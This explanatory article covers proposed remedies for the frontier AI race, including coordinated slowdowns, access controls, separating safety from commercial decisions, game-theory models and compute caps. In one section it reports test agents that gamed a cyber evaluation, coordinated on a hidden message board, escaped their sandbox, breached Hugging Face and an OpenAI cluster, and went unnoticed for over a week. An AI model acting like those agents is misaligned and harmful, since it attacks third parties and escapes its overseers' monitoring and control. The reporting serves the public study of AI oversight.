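# Remedies for the race between frontier AI developers: coordinated slowdowns, limits on access to capability, and separating safety from commercial decisions

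## What is the race between frontier AI developers, and which remedies are proposed?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, four American companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes Grok. Meta also trains large models, and Chinese developers are some way behind. Leaders of all four companies have endorsed a slower pace of development, yet the companies keep building stronger models. The usual explanation is that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

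Proposed remedies for the race fall into three groups. Developers could slow down together, by agreement or under law. Governments or the companies themselves could restrict access to the strongest models and to the means of building them. Or people who do not gain from speed could make the safety decisions. Events in the second half of 2026 made all three active policy questions.

### What the companies compete for

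Frontier AI developers compete first for customers and investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay on the industry's plans to regulate itself, Karpf (2026) described "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". In June, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf noted that by September Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The industry spends much of its money on computing power, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train models and run them for customers.

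The companies also compete for staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that rivals then take much more interest in those practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If he is right, competition can reward care as well as haste, though the evidence here is his own account, which favors his company.

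The developer with the most capable model attracts customers, and their money pays for the chips and staff needed to build the next one. Amodei concedes that the leading company also speeds up the whole field.

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or take less care, because rivals might get ahead. This pressure can affect even developers who accept that the risks are real. In early September 2026, within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* included his remark with several similar ones from people at the leading companies.

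### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Some writers use the term only for the end point of this process, a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own work, uses this stricter sense and adds "We are not there yet". Three months later Amodei, using the term in the broader sense, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

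The automation of AI research is well under way. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase by June, Fortune reported, and the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Code volume is a loose measure of research progress, and OpenAI's figures from September show more clearly where people are still needed. According to Fortune (2026), experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

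The use of AI models in AI research has raised the stakes of the race in two ways. First, if each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, developers have less time to find a model's faults before it helps build a stronger one. Second, a lead becomes more valuable, because a company whose models do useful research can turn a small advantage into a larger one. A company that holds back for a few months may therefore lose more ground than it would have when people did all the research. How much more is uncertain, because nobody knows how much AI will speed up research.

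### From the 2023 pause letter to September 2026

The first well-known attempt to stop the race was an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called for a pause of at least six months in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but the work continued. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to halt the companies, and that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) nonetheless credited the letter with making it respectable to voice deep fears about AI.

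Amodei thinks the pause was a bad idea at the time because researchers would have had little to study during the months they gained. The models of 2023 could barely act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. His reasoning is relevant to every later proposal.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, and kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. On 198 of the 898 tasks, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer, and some tasks had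 no solution.

Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that a server supplying software packages to all the sandboxes also let them leave notes for one another, and on 8 July they set up a message board there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had reached the internet through flaws in the package server. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face passwords and access keys exposed online, and by 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers.

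METR's investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early press accounts had described the attack as a theft of answers, but the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags. They assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

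OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that from 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and took full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the two incidents the next day, and the company announced its part on 21 July. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs.

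The evidence for the attack is strong, since outside investigators read over a thousand transcripts. The evidence on other points is weaker. METR's team looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI tools that it called often unreliable. OpenAI is the source for the later intrusion into its network and for how it came to notice. The incident shows that a leading developer failed for more than a week to see what its own models were doing, but it does not prove that competition caused the lapse.

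On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the frontier developers published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" required "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause or for any company to slow down at that point. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

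Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced a tally from the first evening of 546 signers from Anthropic (about 9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3.3%) and 199 from Google (about 1.9%), based on LinkedIn headcounts. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Most employees did not sign, but a striking number of the most senior researchers did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft, though that softness probably explains some of the signatures.

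Amodei went further on 12 September. In an essay that day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, and he gave two reasons: the acceleration he had seen since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident. His fear was that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over much of the internet. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, while training went on. An extra year or two, he thought, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

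1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
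3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they keep to it.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals replied the same day. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m., saying the direction was right but the details needed work. All three replied on social media, and none committed to anything specific. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the exercise would look like a bid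 to shape regulation in their own favour.

### The three remedies

In a coordinated slowdown, several developers together limit how fast capabilities advance. A law might make every developer wait a fixed number of weeks after finishing a model before using it to develop the next one. Amodei includes "speed limits" of this general kind in an outline for legislation in his November follow-up essay. He rejects a pause, which would completely halt some kind of training or development for a time, as neither feasible nor desirable. Coordination lets a company be careful without losing its place, provided the others also slow down.

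Capability access controls restrict who may use a model, or who may obtain what is needed to copy it or build a rival, such as its trained parameters or advanced chips. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models. These controls may keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them and may slow rivals who are catching up, but they don't stop the developer from continuing to train.

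Structural separation places safety decisions with people or bodies that do not answer to, or profit from, the commercial side of a company. Full separation would give someone with no stake in a launch the power to stop it. Hiring outside safety auditors is a modest step towards this, and companies have agreed to do so by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). However, the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the auditors would still depend for work on the companies that hire them.

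### Four tests for a remedy

Each of these remedies could sound good and do little, or do harm. Four questions help to tell:

1. Does it weaken the incentive to race? If a company still gains by quietly moving faster than the rest, the pressure remains and the rule only adds a reason to hide.
2. Can anyone check compliance? OpenAI's leaders missed a message board running on their own servers, so a company's sincere assurance about its systems may not be enough.
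3. Is it lawful and politically possible? Six days after Amodei's essay, paying subscribers sued the four leading companies over an alleged illegal agreement to slow down, as reported by Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.
4. What new harm might it cause? Limits on access can entrench the companies that already hold the strongest models, and Amodei himself warns that if democracies slow down by more than their current lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

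## Why do developers find it hard to slow down alone?

A developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and research time, while its rivals share any safety benefit without those losses. Some developers might slow down if they knew their rivals had done so. Others might use that chance to pull ahead, and would slow down only under threat of a penalty. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard game for each situation.

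### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between slowing down and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma when each decides whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets 5 points by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 4. A promise from B to slow down doesn't change this, because A does best by racing even if it believes the promise. With a fine of 2 points for racing, however, A would get 3 by racing if B slows and −1 if B races, so slowing down would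 be the better choice in both cases.

If a developer that races while the other slows gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because an accident in a hurried project would hurt it too, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each may run off after a hare. A now does best by slowing down if B slows, and by racing if B races. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. No one has to punish a developer for racing, but A needs good evidence that B will slow down.

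The two games predict different behavior once outsiders confirm that a company's rivals have slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma the company would use the pause to catch up, while in a stag hunt it would slow down too. Statements of intent are weaker evidence of which game fits, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by promising to slow down if others do. The promise doesn't bind it and might persuade a rival to ease off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because any company that slows alone risks defeat, but slowing alone is also a losing move in a stag hunt.

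Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026, thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his own name, Karnofsky (2026) argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also seize that opportunity, so he probably doubts that those companies want mutual restraint at all. If they would rather have everyone race than everyone slow down, no voluntary agreement would attract them, a situation game theorists call deadlock. The leaders and the companies behind them may well be playing different games, in which case assurance that others will slow down could be enough for the leaders, while the companies behind them would slow down only if compelled.

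### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

The payoff table treats caution as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams that each choose how much caution to give up as they race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

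A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the loss from the rival's win, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The loss could be commercial just as easily as it could come from hostility.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D (Δ in the paper). How safe can the leader afford to be? The paper states the answer briefly, and it follows from comparing the follower's two options:

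1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D.
2. The follower's project would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so cutting is worth s − D to the follower.
3. If the follower lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e).
4. The follower holds back as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

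The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The leader chooses complete safety only if e is 0.2 or lower. Two evenly matched teams (D = 0) take no precautions if there is any enmity between them.

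This outcome can occur even if neither team wants it. Suppose that e = 1, D = 0.2 and both teams start at complete safety, a level of 1. The follower cuts its safety to just under 0.8 because that puts it ahead. The leader regains first place by dropping slightly below 1, and the follower cuts again. Each cut is small and sensible on its own, but the cuts end only when the follower has no precautions left and the leader's safety is down to 0.2.

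Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens with more teams, and with teams that know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. For µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
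| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Halving e to 0.5 lowers the two-team figures from 33% and 42% to about 19% and 23%.

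In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. When µ and e are both low, however, it can be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own.

The information in the model concerns capability, so the result does not rule out opening the companies to inspection. An inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping its precautions provides the assurance that a stag hunt requires. Inspectors could do harm if their reports also revealed how close the race was. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to build.

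### What each remedy would change in the model

A coordinated slowdown restricts the teams' choice of safety level, s. Suppose a law set a minimum of 0.5 for both teams in the worked example. The follower could then go no lower than 0.5, so the leader could win with a safety level of 0.7 instead of only 0.2 or 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate this case, but they suggest agreements that would move teams away from the outcome the teams reach on their own.

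Capability access controls affect D and the number of teams. If rivals can't copy the leader's model or buy the chips to match it, the lead grows. Doubling D from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety level, and shutting some teams out usually helps too. But real companies might use a longer lead for something other than safety, and a competitor or country restricted by the controls may feel it has more to lose, which raises e.

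Structural separation lowers e, because someone who earns nothing from a launch loses little when another company launches first. But in the derivation above, e affects the outcome only through the follower's choice. A leader that handed its safety decisions to disinterested people would still face a follower just as eager to undercut it. In this model, separation reduces the danger when followers adopt it, but they receive much less attention than the leader.

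The real race differs from the model in several ways, so the percentages above are not forecasts. In the model, the race ends when one team wins, while real AI companies keep releasing new systems and share a market. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The model also assumes that all teams have the same enmity, e, that they know exactly how risky their projects are, and that precautions always slow them down. Capability is fixed from the start, so a lead cannot help a team get further ahead, as it might once AI systems help to build their successors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these gaps, including unequal enmity and uncertainty about safety levels. The model is more useful for showing whether each quantity raises or lowers the risk.

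### Promises that depend on rivals

As the theory predicts, companies have made some promises of caution conditional on what rivals do, and have dropped unconditional ones when they became burdensome.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in one of these areas if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge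 the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The conditions are real constraints, and if every developer kept to the same ones, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But if a developer that had made no such promise lowered its safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own too, keeping them only slightly stronger, much as the leader does in the model. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for this case, not that it has ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival.

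Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment was always weaker than many people believed, because it had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its protections whenever another developer was about to pass one of the capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

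Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but moved the stronger security needed to stop hostile states from stealing a model into the recommendations. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strict protections that it could relax if rivals were lax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

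Anthropic's main reason was a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in remarks that Futurism reproduced that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

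The model gives this argument only partial support. If the leader in the two-team example insists on complete safety, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%. This follows from Armstrong and colleagues' rules, though they do not discuss it. A third team close behind the second can reverse the result, because those two then race each other and the gap between them replaces D. Anthropic's withdrawal would therefore make matters worse if the companies left in front were closer to one another than they had been to Anthropic, or cared less about safety. That is plausible when there are several strong developers, but it is not true of every race.

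Anthropic had other reasons as well. It had expected its thresholds to give a clear signal of danger that would persuade governments and other developers to act. But Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet it could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused during this period would look deluded and would help its rivals raise money and recruit.

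Karnofsky also thinks the old promise distorted the company's work by putting pressure on staff to conclude that a model was still below the higher thresholds. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without a pause that might last for years. He denies that the change was a response to newly dangerous models, and does not rule out a unilateral pause in future. In April, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it remains free to pause, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

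Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to accept much of this reasoning. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not have kept, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they also see value in the promise, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and keeping it would have credibly signaled that the company believed its own warnings. An official report that the risk is too high would not have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway.

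An appendix to Anthropic's new policy bears on the choice between the two games. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model able to do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only while it believes it has "a significant lead". This is close to the rule in the game-theory model, where a leader can add only as much safety as its lead allows. If all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay until it does, as a company in a stag hunt would. A company can rarely know its competitors' protections or even the abilities of their unreleased models, so the assurance that would trigger these commitments does not yet exist. Karnofsky therefore treats them as signals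 of intent.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI did stop some of its work on its own in the summer of 2026, which a simple reading of the theory would not predict. It did so partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The pauses differed in scope and length, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

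- Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of this fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
- For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.
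- On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and so was much of the work on Astra, until each project met stricter security rules.

New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that smaller training runs and product work continued throughout. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), 16 days after it published its detailed account of the pauses.

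The two-week pause is largely consistent with the theory. OpenAI's agents had broken into its own network, so carrying on exposed the company itself to harm, and it lost little of its position in two weeks. The hold on its largest run is harder to reconcile with the theory, since OpenAI gave no date for lifting it. Outsiders could not check any of these pauses at the time, so the evidence for them is the company's own account.

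OpenAI's written policy had some influence, though less than its wording suggests. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it let some Astra training and testing continue under the new security rules. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework after Astra may have reached that level. OpenAI had just slowed part of its work without any tools for coordinating with other developers. Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters at the time that the industry should start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries".

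### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei's "race to the top" challenges the assumption, made throughout the discussion so far, that precautions only make a company lose ground. If careful companies attract better staff and more customers, those gains make up for part of the ground they lose. In the model, this means that a team gains less by skimping on safety. That corresponds to a higher µ, which lowers the danger in every version of the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely fixed µ, but Amodei claims that a company can shift it by example.

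Amodei accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a race to the top can help counter it. His main evidence is what Anthropic's recruits tell rival employers. He adds that customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure, and that competitors can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate it because it works through many scattered decisions.

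OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks. Some companies also copied the filters that Anthropic built to block help with biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse in this area without the pressure of its written policy. The practices spread even though some of them cost money. This doesn't prove that hiring or customers caused the spread, since companies worried about the same risks might have adopted similar policies anyway.

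Critics reply that other companies do not copy the most demanding promises, and that imitation can also spread weaker ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Williams and Freund share a milder form of this worry. They note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now cite its example to weaken their own, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

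Karnofsky concedes much of the critics' case. He does not believe a policy of this kind will make any frontier company slow down significantly by itself. He now hopes that companies will copy one another's visible good work, such as candid risk reports, and that regulators will gradually require the measures that "don't slow them down". The evidence so far suggests that the race to the top can achieve little more than this. Competition has spread filters, reports and written frameworks, which a company can adopt without losing its place, but it has not yet produced a lasting slowdown, which would put a company behind its rivals.

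## What would a coordinated slowdown limit?

An agreement or law to slow AI development must specify what it limits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) sorts the options into three types. An input limit caps the resources, chiefly computing power, used to improve models. A safety gate is a standard that a developer must meet before it may continue training or release a model. A speed limit restricts how much progress a developer may make in a given time, or sets a minimum wait between steps.

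Leicht distinguishes pacing from safety regulation in general. A government could slow development without regulating how companies make their models safe, or do the reverse. He expects politicians to step in soon in any case. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, gives the fullest list of methods. The nonprofit wrote it in about a week in August 2026, just after the employees' open letter, and calls its proposals tentative. Besides a temporary pause, the options are minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and a cap on the risk that each company may create.

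### Input limits

An input limit restricts the share of a developer's chips that goes into research and training. Most of the rest do inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests requiring each frontier developer to devote 70% of its computing power to inference for outside customers. The companies would still earn money from those chips. A 100% requirement would amount to a pause, because no chips would remain for training.

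A law could start the limit on a fixed date or at a milestone. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the "Automated Coder" milestone, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, divided as in an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a more detailed plan from the same group. Without a limit, 64,000 chips are used to make models more capable and about 20,000 serve customers. Of the rest, 7,000 are idle, 4,000 run monitors that look for misuse, and 4,000 do research that does not improve capabilities. Under the 70% rule, 70,000 chips serve customers. If the numbers for idle chips, monitors and other research stay the same, 15,000 remain for improving models, less than a quarter of the earlier number. Fewer remain if the monitors have to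 grow with customer use. The AI Futures Project would also require at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5,000 for improving models.

Progress would slow by a smaller factor than the cut in chips, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a tenfold cut in research computing power made progress about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, a cut from 64,000 chips to 15,000 would make progress roughly three times slower.

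Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems doing AI research, by about a year. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, but they would use the time to establish a more durable agreement.

These estimates depend on how much AI research needs computing power, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the simple model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that use a lot of computing power, and it rules out runaway progress through software alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines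 36 past training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The computing resources used to develop the more demanding innovations doubled each year, which suggests that a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time. But Barnett concluded that caps alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically. Both studies were done before AI agents did as much of the research as they do now.

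A percentage cap also loosens as a company grows. If the company in the example doubles its chips, its 15% becomes 30,000 research chips. After a second doubling, it is 60,000, almost as many as before the rule. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities to know when to lower it.

Leicht grants that input limits are easy to measure and to agree on, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Several methods are already apparent:

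- A developer could let an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data back. The computing power would count as customer use. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy such data or to train on their customers' use of a model.
- Before a pause, a developer could generate a large stock of training data for later.
- A developer could label capability research as something else, since many projects serve several purposes.
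- If the law lets companies choose how to measure computing power, each could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

The last of these has been proposed in California, where Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may put into frontier research, at a percentage it does not yet specify. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, point out that it lets each developer choose how to count its computing operations. A company with many types of chip could therefore divide them between research and customers in whatever way gave the lowest reported research share. Startups could also do AI research with the largest developers' models without adding to those developers' totals, and those developers might then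 obtain the results. Lifland and several co-authors work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They support the bill despite these criticisms, and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

An input limit would also burden some companies more than others. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move computing power from research to inference. He adds that a cynic would note that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

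### Safety gates

A safety gate depends on a finding about a model or a company. An early design for the whole industry dates from September 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. A developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
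3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The first developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Everyone resumes work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models in that form.

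Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a developer comply. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure pushes developers to do it. In the second, developers agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who tests their models and tells the other developers when a model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

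The third step makes this a remedy for the race, because rivals stop too. OpenAI's partial pauses in the summer of 2026 had no such step. But the third step protects a developer only if its closest rivals have "similar" models, and Alaga and Schuett do not define the term. A company slightly behind could argue that its models are too different, carry on, and catch up.

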